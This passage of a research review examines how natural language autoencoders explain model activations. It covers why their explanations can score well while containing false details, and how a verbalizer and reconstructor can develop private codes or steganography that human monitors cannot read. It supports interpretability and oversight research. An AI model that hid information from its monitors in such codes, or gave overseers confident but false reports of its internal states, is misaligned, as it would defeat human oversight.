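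The first term is the reader's average surprise at $y$ without the text, and the second is the average surprise with it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible model, the difference is the ordinary mutual information. For a more limited reader, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so processing a text can add usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and translating an obscure explanation into plain English might too.

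FVE is itself a measure of usable information. Suppose the reader predicts an activation with a Gaussian centred on the reconstruction $\hat h$, with a variance of ½ in every dimension. The surprise is then $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ plus a constant, and the usable information is

$$\mathbb{E}\|h-\bar h\|^2-\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat h\|^2=\text{FVE}\times\mathbb{E}\|h-\bar h\|^2$$

Xu and colleagues prove this for linear readers, and the same algebra applies to neural networks. A high FVE therefore shows that the text helps the reconstructor predict activations. A human auditor is a different reader with a different aim, such as finding out whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker.

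Lek and colleagues come closer to measuring what an independent reader can use from an explanation. They paired 1,316 similar texts and wrote a question for each pair that its two texts answer differently. For "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", the question could be who lent the book. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model that was not trained with the NLAs, read an explanation of an activation from one of the texts and chose between the two answers. Without the explanation it could only guess, so it was missing exactly one bit of information.

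For NLAs of three open models, explanations from the end of the warm start supplied 0.27 to 0.42 of that bit on average, and those from the second half of training supplied 0.45 to 0.71. The explanations therefore contain specific information that an outside reader can use, and training on reconstruction increased the amount. Nearly all the increase came in the first 200 of 1,600 training steps. But the reader was a language model, and its task didn't require judging whether the explanations were true.

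### A false detail in a good score

Suppose an activation comes from a conversation about unpaid rent. The theme accounts for 60% of the variance and the last token for 25%. Another 5% depends on whether the user is the tenant or the landlord, and the reconstructor never recovers the remaining 10%. An explanation that gets everything right has an FVE of 0.90. If it leaves out the user's role, the reconstructor uses the average for that part, and the FVE is 0.85.

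Now suppose the explanation gives a false detail, and the reconstructor treats it exactly as it would a true one. It leaves out the correct vector $v$ and adds a wrong vector $v'$ of the same length. The error from the detail is

$$\|v-v'\|^2=\|v\|^2+\|v'\|^2-2\,v\cdot v'$$

If the two vectors are at right angles, the last term is zero, the error is 5% + 5%, or 10% of the variance, and the FVE falls to 0.80. If the vectors have a cosine of 0.8, as they might for two closely related details, the error is only 2%.

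| The detail in the explanation | Error as a share of variance | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| False but closely related | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Omitted | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| False and unrelated | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An auditor who mistakes the tenant for the landlord has misunderstood the conversation, but this error lowers the score by at most 0.10. A false detail can even score better than no detail if it is close enough to the truth. An auditor also can't identify the mistake from the score, because an explanation with the right detail would also score 0.80 if it captured only 15 of the 25 points for the last token.

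### Identifying an activation without describing it

Successful reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to recreate the activation, but not that its claims are true. FVE measures only how closely the reconstructed vector matches the original. Šekrst and Geld argue that a false NLA explanation can still lead to the right activation, just as "the man in the blue coat" can pick out the right person in a room even if the coat is green.

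Denamganaï distinguishes two games. An NLA trains on the reconstruction game, in which the listener has no alternatives to rule out. A monitor has to play a different game, in which the listener chooses between rival statements about the same activation. Asking whether a claim is true, for example, means choosing between the claim and its negation. Because the verbalizer trains only on the reconstruction game, training doesn't reward it for writing explanations that exclude false alternatives.

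A good explanation must also be specific. Denamganaï measures the informativeness of a statement $c$ as $-\log\mu(c)$, where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations for which $c$ is true. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so $\mu(c) = 1$ and its informativeness is zero.

Denamganaï tested whether NLA explanations can succeed at the first game and fail at the second, using Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The NLA's own reconstructor stood in for a human monitor. It turned each candidate explanation into a vector, and the candidate whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the actual activation won. This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the activation itself, which a human monitor can't read.

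The first test compared each original explanation with explanations of activations from eight other conversations. The original explanation scored better in all 320 comparisons. This agrees with Chalnev's finding that a reconstruction is usually closest to its own original activation.

In the second test, another model changed one claim in the original explanation and kept 96 to 98% of the tokens. For example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a statement about the user's field. Some changes were only synonyms, such as "advantages" for "benefits", so Denamganaï kept only the 48% of rivals that a judge model judged to have a different meaning. These covered 35 conversations. The original explanation beat these rivals 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is not clearly better than chance. Changing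 two or four claims instead of one made little difference.

The score may still be weakly sensitive to false claims. Denamganaï also tried six ways of swapping a word without deliberately making a claim false, and the original beat those versions 48 to 51% of the time. The versions with a false claim lost somewhat more often, but the intervals overlap.

The geometry helps to explain why the signal is so weak. The reconstructions of the original explanations were about 22 degrees away from the actual activations. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost exactly at right angles to the existing error. A small sideways step hardly changes the distance to the target. If $\theta$ is the new angle to the activation, then

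$$\cos\theta=\cos 22^\circ\times\cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives an angle of about 22.06 degrees. The increase of 0.06 degrees matches the average that Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. Using another conversation's explanation added 23.86 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as a false claim, although a separate rewriting test suggests that a private code is not to blame.

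### How general is the result?

Denamganaï offers an argument from smoothness for why other NLAs should behave in the same way. Suppose the reconstructor's output can move by at most an angle $L$ for each unit of changed wording, and a rival changes a share $w$ of the words. The average difference between the two scores can then be at most $CLw$, where $C$ is a constant that converts angles to cosines. If the difference also varies between conversations like Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of comparisons that the original wins is at most

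$$\frac12+\frac{CLw}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

With only 2% of the words changed, this is close to one half unless $L$ is large compared with the noise. But $L$ could be large for some words. For example, adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its wording, but a language model can respond strongly to it.

The bound is one of several conjectures that Denamganaï states without proof. The weakest is that an NLA can be optimal at reconstruction, identify every activation and still be almost useless for telling true claims from false ones. The rent example suggests how this could happen, since a false statement about the detail would add less to the reconstruction error as the detail's share of the variance shrank towards zero. The strongest is that nearly every optimal NLA has this weakness. Denamganaï thinks this is probably false, because in some settings the claims that matter for truth may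 also be the ones that matter for reconstruction.

Denamganaï's suggestion that the reconstructor's result is an upper limit for human monitors is also uncertain, because the cosine may not use all the information in the reconstructor's output. A small probe trained on that output distinguished original explanations from reworded ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the cosine. Denamganaï has not yet tried the probe on rival explanations with false claims, but another reader might do better than the cosine there too.

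The experiment also can't show whether an NLA gives a monitor any information that the conversation doesn't. In Denamganaï's framework, a monitor's input settles a claim if the claim is true of every run of the model that could have produced that input. Adding an explanation to the conversation can therefore help a monitor only with claims that the conversation doesn't settle. The experiment covers only claims about the conversation's content, so someone might have found nearly all the false ones just by reading the conversation, but Denamganaï did not run that comparison.

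The most questionable assumption is that the original explanation is true. Denamganaï acknowledges that this sidesteps the problem of finding out what an activation encodes. Lek and colleagues had a language model check explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B against other source texts, and it found 92.6% of the claims unsupported or contradicted. If many of the original claims in Denamganaï's experiment were also false, many comparisons were between two false statements, and even a perfect judge of truth could only guess in those cases.

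The result could depend heavily on how many of the altered claims were true to begin with. Suppose half were, and the reconstructor won 50% of the comparisons in which both versions were false. To win 60.2% overall, it would have to win about 70% of the comparisons in which the original claim was true. If only a quarter of the claims were true to begin with, it would have to win about 91% of those comparisons. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to check the original claims against the conversations first and alter only those that are true.

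## Why do false statements survive the test?

Anyone who has the input text can check the statements about it in an NLA's explanation, and many of them are false. An explanation usually gets the subject of the text roughly right but the names, numbers and quotations wrong. Some false details survive training because they barely increase the reconstruction error, and others because they reduce it.

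### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each explanation, judged whether the text supported them, and sorted them by how specific they were.

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
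| Entity | It mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | An alleged quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For the passage on Korean records, the NLA named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage never mentions.

The team also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. For each claim in the final explanation, they counted how many of the earlier explanations also contained it. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, so the researchers read explanations mainly for their themes and trust a specific claim more when it appears at several positions.

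Recurrence probably helps because neighbouring activations share much of their information about the text, while an invented detail can vary between explanations. But the same verbalizer produces all the explanations, so repetition is not independent confirmation. For example, Chalnev's verbalizer gave a few stock answers to arithmetic problems, and these would have recurred too.

In another test, the team deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false one. The reconstructor therefore relied most on true claims, but false claims that were on topic also helped it somewhat. Both differences were noisy in individual transcripts, so an auditor can't reliably identify a false claim by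 deleting it and checking the error.

### Does training make explanations less truthful?

The share of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training in the three Claude models, although we might expect it to fall if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the lack of change makes it less likely that reinforcement learning directly encourages false claims.

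Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and got a less reassuring result. They tracked an index combining the share of claims the text doesn't support with the number of writing defects. The index rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. By the end of training, 78 to 84% of the claims had no support in the text. The share was similar, at 76 to 93%, for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, and the unsupported claims took up more than half of the words.

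The two teams used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. "Unsupported" is also a broader category than "false". The judge was given only the text up to the activation, so it might have marked a reasonable expectation about the next words as unsupported. However, in a third experiment, also on an open model, claims became less accurate during training.

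### A warm start on false descriptions

That experiment tested how much an NLA depends on the descriptions it learns from in the warm start. Researchers used Anthropic's code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, varying only Claude's descriptions. They used 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's run, and their unmodified NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

The researchers first added one sentence to every description, declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. They chose this view because Qwen is very unlikely to hold it. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the sentence. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the run, the sentence had disappeared completely.

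Next they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions so that it would be hard to remove. For instance, Claude compared the momentum of an unfinished list to Carthage's merchant networks. This took slightly longer to disappear. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, two out of 1,000 still mentioned it, but neither expressed any affection for it, and one was about Carthage College.

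The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on explanations. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor, and so does a metaphor. The verbalizer gets a higher reward by using that space for something that varies with the activation.

In the main experiment, Claude identified the features of each text and then wrote something related but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it claimed they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then trained an NLA on these descriptions in the usual way. To compare it with the normal NLA, they had Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and score each claim from 0 to 1, with lenient partial credit. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, since nobody knows for certain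 what the activation encodes.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA's final score was only 0.02 worse than the first's, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction made the second NLA's explanations slightly more truthful, but it made the normal NLA's considerably less truthful. The training removed the remarks about Carthage because they were useless to the reconstructor, but it did not remove statements just because they were false.

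The researchers offer two hypotheses for the high score. The first is that the few true parts of an explanation are enough for a good reconstruction. Even when Claude was writing falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. For example, the description of the workshop stated that the final word "wheat" closed a digression about Japanese pottery. That claim is false, but the reconstructor can still use it to identify the last word. An NLA's claims can therefore be almost entirely false and still convey a lot of correct information.

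Good evidence supports this hypothesis. Earlier work found that deleting the last of an explanation's three paragraphs, which is about the final token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two hardly affected it. The researchers also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's normal descriptions, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps. The first two paragraphs, whether true or false, seem to add very little to the reconstruction.

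The other hypothesis is that the false claims vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. The claims might share the text's theme, or Claude might tend to make similar false claims about similar texts. The researchers compare this with subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's number sequences picks up that model's preference for a particular animal.

A separate test on an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B suggests that false details carry information. A judge model found that the input text didn't support about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's explanations. Replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by an average of 0.22, while rewriting the topic and style but keeping the details lowered it by only 0.07. On Anthropic's released NLAs, the drops were 0.39 and 0.10. Some of the loss from replacing details may have come from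 changing correct quotations of the input's last few words.

An example from Lek and colleagues shows how a false name might help reconstruction. In the text, someone called Jonn Hart has the real name Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation contained three different names, including Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Both are wrong, but the reconstructor can infer from them that the text gives a person's full name, and their surnames end in the same letters as the right one.

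Both hypotheses could be true, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes. The experiments also used fairly small models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the normal Qwen NLA (0.61 compared with 0.70), yet a much larger share of its claims seems to have been true. Different judges assessed the two NLAs' claims, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

### Why guessing can pay

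An extension of the rent example, again with invented numbers, shows why training might reward a verbalizer for guessing. A fully correct explanation had an FVE of 0.90, and omitting a detail that accounted for 5% of the variance lowered the FVE to 0.85. Suppose that detail is the city where the user lives, and the verbalizer names a city and is right with probability $q$. A wrong city's vector is as long as the right city's vector and at right angles to it.

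If the reconstructor took every named city at face value, guessing would pay only when the verbalizer was right more than half the time. But the reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's explanations, so it can learn how often the named city is right. Suppose it adds the named city's vector multiplied by $q$, which gives the smallest average error. When the city is right, the error is $(1-q)^2$ of the detail's variance. When it is wrong, the whole correct vector is missing and a wrong vector of length $q$ takes its place, so the error is $1+q^2$. The average is

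$$q(1-q)^2+(1-q)(1+q^2)=1-q^2$$

Leaving the city out gives an error of 1. Guessing therefore beats silence whenever $q$ is above zero.

| How often the guess is right | FVE if the reconstructor takes it at face value | FVE if the reconstructor discounts it |
|---|---|---|
| No guess | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 24% | 0.824 | 0.853 |
| 50% | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| 80% | 0.880 | 0.882 |

The 24% row uses the accuracy of details in the NLA for Opus 4.6. At that accuracy, naming the right city raises the FVE by 0.021 and naming the wrong one lowers it by 0.003. Naming a city therefore raises the FVE on average, even though the verbalizer names the wrong one about three times out of four.

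The reconstructor in this example treats the name of the city as a weak hint. A human reader, who doesn't know how often the verbalizer is right, sees only a confident statement. The verbalizer could write "possibly" before its less reliable guesses, which would help both the reader and the reconstructor, but only if it left the word off its more reliable ones.

The illustration ignores the token limit. Under a limit, a guess has to improve the reconstruction more than whatever else the verbalizer could write in its place, and a gain of 0.003 might not be enough. In real activations, a wrong detail may also be close to the truth, which makes guessing more useful than the formula suggests. The argument fits the rise in unsupported claims in the open models better than it fits the flat rate in the Claude models.

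### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto's audit, published in July 2026, measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. It used Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. A language model extracted 1,517 specific claims from the explanations. For each one, the open model Gemma-4-12B rewrote the explanation, replacing the claim with a false alternative and leaving the rest unchanged. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if the change lowered the reconstruction score by more than a threshold.

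| Threshold | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

The unedited explanations averaged 0.84 on the same scale, so they passed the test comfortably even though changing almost any single claim made no measurable difference. This agrees with Denamganaï's finding that a small edit moves the reconstruction almost at right angles to its existing error.

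The result depends heavily on whether the editing model changes only the intended claim. Dingeto first tried a closed commercial model, but only 68.4% of its edits met this standard. Most of the others also rewrote the surrounding text, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times larger. Gemma's edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a control test, the score detected a topic that the activation was known to encode only 28% of the time. If flipping missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share of grounded claims would be about 7.5%. This estimate is rough because the control added topics to an explanation instead of changing a claim.

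The share may also be low because many of the claims were false before the edit. In the city example, changing the right city to a wrong one raises the error, but changing one wrong city to another makes no difference on average, even if the reconstructor uses the name. In a related experiment, Dingeto's judge found about 75% of claims false. So perhaps only a quarter of the flips could have raised the error much, though 2% is still well below that.

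The reconstruction depends on the explanation as a whole. Paraphrasing it preserved 89% of the score, while masking all the content words left only 4%. Dingeto concludes that the score comes from the gist of the text and not from specific facts. But in the test on Qwen3.6-27B, replacing the specifics hurt reconstruction more than rewriting the topic did, which suggests the opposite. The two results may be compatible, because the Qwen test replaced all the specifics at once, including quotations, whereas Dingeto changed one claim at a time. Several names that all suggest the same kind of text could affect the score together even if each has little effect alone.

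### Details the activation may not contain

A verbalizer can't read a detail that isn't in the activation. Dingeto trained linear probes to recover specific facts and the gist of the text from single activations. On a scale corrected for chance, the probes scored about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the gist. Averaging the activations over many positions raised the gist score to as much as 50%. The score for specific facts was about the same at every position and every layer from 16 to 27.

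Dingeto also took 316 false claims for which the correct value was a single token and applied the model's output layer directly to its internal activations. The correct token was among the 50 most probable only 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads, and 10.1% of the time at layer 27. An NLA that read a later layer might therefore get a few more details right, but these methods could not recover most of the details at any layer.

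Linear probes can miss information that a more complex method could extract, so Dingeto's results don't prove that the details are absent. A verbalizer can also get a detail wrong even when that detail is present, as in Chalnev's test with two-digit answers.

The warm start may teach the verbalizer to supply details whether or not it can read them from the activation. Claude writes its descriptions with the full text in view, and is prompted to be specific and invited to quote examples. The verbalizer then has to produce the same names and quotations from one activation. If the activation doesn't contain them, the verbalizer can only learn to write likely ones instead. Reinforcement learning could correct this habit, but is unlikely to if a wrong detail barely lowers the reward.

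### What the verbalizer already knows

A detail that isn't in the activation may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues studied this problem in two methods that predate NLAs (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025). Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, and Patchscopes inserts an activation into an untrained model while the model processes a prompt.

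In an earlier benchmark, verbalizers had to state facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that was given the text but not the activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, this model got 64% right on average, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes got 38%. The benchmark therefore couldn't show whether a verbalizer had extracted anything from the activations beyond the country's identity.

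To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people and trained the target model on their biographies. In the first version of the biographies, a person's name gave some clue to their country and tastes. The second version shuffled these attributes among the people, and the third replaced them with invented ones. On questions about country, LIT's accuracy was 72% on the first version, 3% on the second and zero on the third.

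A score of zero could just mean that the activations didn't contain the answer. The shuffled version is more direct evidence that the verbalizer was using its own associations. When it read activations from a model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. The target model had learned that a person came from one country, but the verbalizer tended to give the country that the person's name suggested.

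Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving the verbalizer facts about invented people that the target model had never seen. A verbalizer that only translated activations would have had no basis for its answers. LIT answered correctly 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing among them would be right at least 10% of the time. The lower figures are close to that, but the higher ones are difficult to explain unless the verbalizer identified the person and added facts it had been given.

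*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports the same problem in oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. These models contain information about subjects censored in China but often refuse to discuss them. An oracle built from the same model contains that information too, so if it correctly states what the model withholds, the information may not have come from the activations. On some of these prompts, the oracle revealed more when it received no activations.

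An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so it should seldom know things that the target doesn't. But this also makes it hard to tell whether a fact in an explanation came from the target or the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from made-up documents about an Oxford study of biases in AI training. The explanations sometimes named the study, although the NLA's training texts contained none of those documents. The verbalizer already had some knowledge of the study because it started as a copy of this version of Haiku. An auditor investigating what the model knows can use the clue whichever source it came from, but it doesn't prove that the activation being explained represented the study.

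But verbalizers don't rely only on their own knowledge. In the Taboo experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, they sometimes named secret words that only the target models had learned.

### Copying and guessing the text

A verbalizer can also recover some of the input text from an activation and describe it, or invent similar text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* uses the term "text inversion" for cases where an oracle answers a question by paraphrasing nearby words. The resulting statements can be true, but they may tell someone who has read the text nothing new about the model.

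Li and colleagues showed that text inversion could account for much of a verbalizer's apparent success. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at one layer, then had a language model answer the benchmark questions from the reconstructed text. This method was 82% accurate on currencies, compared with 79% for LIT, and it roughly matched or beat LIT on most of the six kinds of question. With a single activation, the reconstructed text was less accurate and the answers were worse. This case is closer to an NLA's, since an NLA also receives one activation at a time.

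When the recovery is imperfect, the explanation can contain a false quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a rhyme in which a character "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation quoted this as "saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it" and invented a user who asked for help with some rhymes. If Chalnev is right that the reward favours guessing the surrounding text, a near miss can score almost as well as the real line.

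NLA explanations contain more than a restatement of the input. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the actual text in place of the explanation, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Dingeto acknowledges that part of the drop occurred because the reconstructor was trained on explanations rather than ordinary text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, and it did much better, so the low score is a poor measure of how much of the activation the text could reproduce.

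*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests what oracles can read beyond the text, using three tasks in which recovering nearby words doesn't help. The oracle performed at or near chance on all three. In the first, it had to give the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, but it produced the same few numbers regardless of the problem, as Chalnev's verbalizer had. In the second, it had to detect that a user's preference had changed the model's answer, when the model's written reasoning never mentioned the user. In the third, it had to notice that a puzzle lacked necessary information. For 53 of 54 neutral phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning about both complete and incomplete puzzles, the oracle gave the same answer in both cases.

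The oracle did better at explaining why a model had stopped and changed course in its reasoning. To check whether it was reading the model's state, the researchers introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning and kept the wording identical where the model changed course. The oracle's correct updates to its answer usually came from repeating a keyword that appeared just before that point.

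These oracles trained largely on predicting nearby words, which could explain why they rely so much on those words. They could still detect some things that weren't visible in the text. When the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it appeared in the model's writing.

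## Can an explanation carry information that its reader cannot see?

A false detail can help the reconstructor through a clue that a person could also use, as when an invented surname ended in the same letters as the real one. A private code, by contrast, is wording that gives the reconstructor information different from what the words mean to a human reader. This is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another, but two models can develop such a code without any intention to hide anything.

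Dingeto gives an example from a small NLA that describes stories built from a template. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer placed her at the market with a mirror, and said she goes on to paint and finds a shell. This explanation scored 0.94. Dingeto then replaced each detail with another of the same kind. Replacing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, so the reconstructor was using these words although all three are false. Replacing "shell", which is also false, made no difference, so the reconstructor was not using it. "Paint" is the oddest case because the activation came from a point before the story mentioned any activity, so the word presumably carried some other information.

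If the reconstruction depends on a false word, that word may be a private code, or it may be a hint that anyone could use. To show that it is a code, a researcher also has to show that a reader from outside the pair can't recover the information.

### Why training can produce a code

The best reconstruction from an explanation is the mean of the activations for which the verbalizer writes that explanation, whatever its words mean in English. Suppose a verbalizer and reconstructor always use the right place name, and then both swap "market" and "forest". The verbalizer now writes "market" for every forest, the reconstructor treats "market" as a forest, and the error stays the same. Dingeto's stories have 12 possible places, so the 12 words can be assigned to them in 12! (about 479 million) ways. All of these assignments reconstruct equally well, but only one matches what the words mean in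 English.

A verbalizer and reconstructor can move away from English in small steps. Suppose the verbalizer can't tell from an activation where a story is set, so it names a place more or less at random. By chance, it writes "market" slightly more often when the story contains a compass. The reconstructor learns to shift its output towards compass stories whenever it receives "market". The verbalizer then gets a higher reward for writing "market" in compass stories, so it does so more often, and the connection gets stronger.

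The KL penalty for drifting from the starting version does not always prevent this. If the starting version guesses evenly among the 12 places, always writing "market" for a certain activation adds β log 12 to the penalty, exactly as much as always writing the correct place. The penalty preserves a word's meaning only to the extent that the starting version already used the word correctly.

### A photograph hidden in a map

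CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017, developed a code in much the same way. It consists of a network $F$ that turns aerial photographs into maps and a network $G$ that turns maps into photographs. Two further networks check that the results look like real maps and photographs. Training also penalises any difference between an image and its copy after a round trip:

$$\|G(F(x))-x\|+\|F(G(y))-y\|$$

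The maps must therefore look right and let $G$ recover the photograph, just as an NLA's explanations must stay close to English and let the reconstructor recover the activation.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. When they sent a new photograph through both networks, the copy was nearly identical to the original, including details that were not visible on the map. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared in the copy. When the researchers increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty.

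They then damaged the maps to find out where the information was. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to see, changed the copy almost as much as stronger noise. JPEG compression destroyed the copy. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect, so the copy depended mostly on the fine pattern rather than the visible streets and blocks.

Chu and colleagues explain that many photographs match the same map, because a map leaves out details like roof colour and the position of trees. A normal map therefore doesn't contain enough information to recover the original photograph. An NLA has a similar problem, because an activation contains more information than a short text can describe.

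The second network, $G$, also helped to create the code. The researchers started from an arbitrary map and adjusted it until $G$ produced a photograph of their choice. The adjustment was invisible, and the adjustment needed became smaller as training continued. $G$ had become more sensitive to faint signals because that sensitivity lowered the shared error.

### Drift between agents

A code hidden in text has to lie in the choice and order of words, because text has no equivalent of faint noise in a pixel. Researchers who train pairs of agents to communicate have seen such codes form, and call the process language drift. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one model translate French into English and another translate that English into German, and rewarded the pair only for the German. The German's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human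 translation on a 100-point scale, rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. In one run, the first model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases, although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

Rewarding fluent English restored much of its quality, but the meaning still drifted. The fluency reward did not depend on the French sentence, so it could not favour a correct translation over any other equally fluent sentence. The best results came from also rewarding sentences that matched a picture of the scene. An NLA's KL penalty is stricter than the fluency reward because it depends on how probable the text is given a particular activation.

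Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tried a similar KL penalty in a game where a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it. Before the speaker trained for the game, its captions worked about equally well for a listener model and for people. After training without the penalty, the listener model picked the right picture 82% of the time and people 62%. With the penalty, the figures were 79% and 69%, so the gap fell from 20 percentage points to 10.

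In another version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training on the game's rewards also changed how both agents processed images, the listener model picked the target 96% of the time and people 88%. One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both pictures, so people had to guess, but the listener model chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had come to use the sentence to mean something narrower, such as a yellow hat, or even to indicate the picture's brightness.

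### How to look for a code

Most tests change an explanation in a way that should not matter to a reader of plain English, then measure how much worse the reconstruction gets.

| Change | Warning sign | What the change leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, or replace words with synonyms | Large loss | Every claim, true or false |
| Translate into French | Large loss | Every claim, true or false |
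| Shuffle the passages | Large loss | The wording of each passage |
| Mask the content words | Small loss | Function words and punctuation |
| Replace the reconstructor | Large loss on false claims but not on true ones | Any convention both reconstructors share |

Masking works in the opposite way to the other tests. If the reconstruction stayed good after the nouns and verbs were removed, the information would have to be in parts of the text that mean little to a person.

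A large loss can also occur without hidden information, if a careless paraphrase drops a claim or the new reconstructor is weaker than the old one. The last test therefore compares false claims with true ones.

### Released NLAs do well on the rewriting tests

FVE fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French or shuffled their passages. If the pair were gradually building a code into the wording of the explanations, the drops would have grown over training, but they did not.

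Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially, and the loss may have grown late in training. One shortened the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make the text coherent. The team expected these losses because both rewrites remove information. That explains the summaries well, but the coherence result is more ambiguous. If an explanation gives three different names for one person, the three guesses together may give the reconstructor more information than any one of them. A careful person might also learn something from the set, or only the reconstructor might be able to use it.

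Denamganaï ran a similar test on 60 conversations with the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that had taken no part in the NLA's training rewrote each explanation without changing its claims. The median shift in the reconstruction was 2.1% of the shift caused by using an explanation from a different conversation. Both the original and rewritten explanations picked out the right activation from 40 candidates 91.7% of the time. Denamganaï had predicted that rewriting would do substantial damage, because agents that train together often settle on arbitrary conventions.

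About 5% of the rewrites, however, moved the reconstruction by more than 25% of the distance, and Denamganaï could not predict which ones from reading them. When the same amount of wording was changed, the outsider's rewrites also did somewhat more damage than replacement words from the verbalizer itself, by 7.3 percentage points (standard error 3.4). The rewriting model was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B, the model the NLA is based on, so the test can't rule out conventions that both models learned before the NLA existed.

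In Dingeto's audit of the same NLA, the score kept 83% of its value when words were replaced with synonyms and 85% when function words such as "the" and "of" were masked, but it collapsed without the content words.

Shuffling all the words preserved only 37% of the score. In Denamganaï's test, shuffling changed the reconstruction by 15.2%, about seven times as much as a rewrite did. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that any convention the pair shares is in the word order. But word order matters in ordinary English too, so a person who read a shuffled sentence about a landlord and a tenant might not know who was suing whom.

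Some of Anthropic's early runs without a warm start produced garbled text, and these tests would probably have given a different result on it. Garbled text is the less dangerous kind of code because nobody would mistake it for an explanation.

### Codes in a synthetic setting

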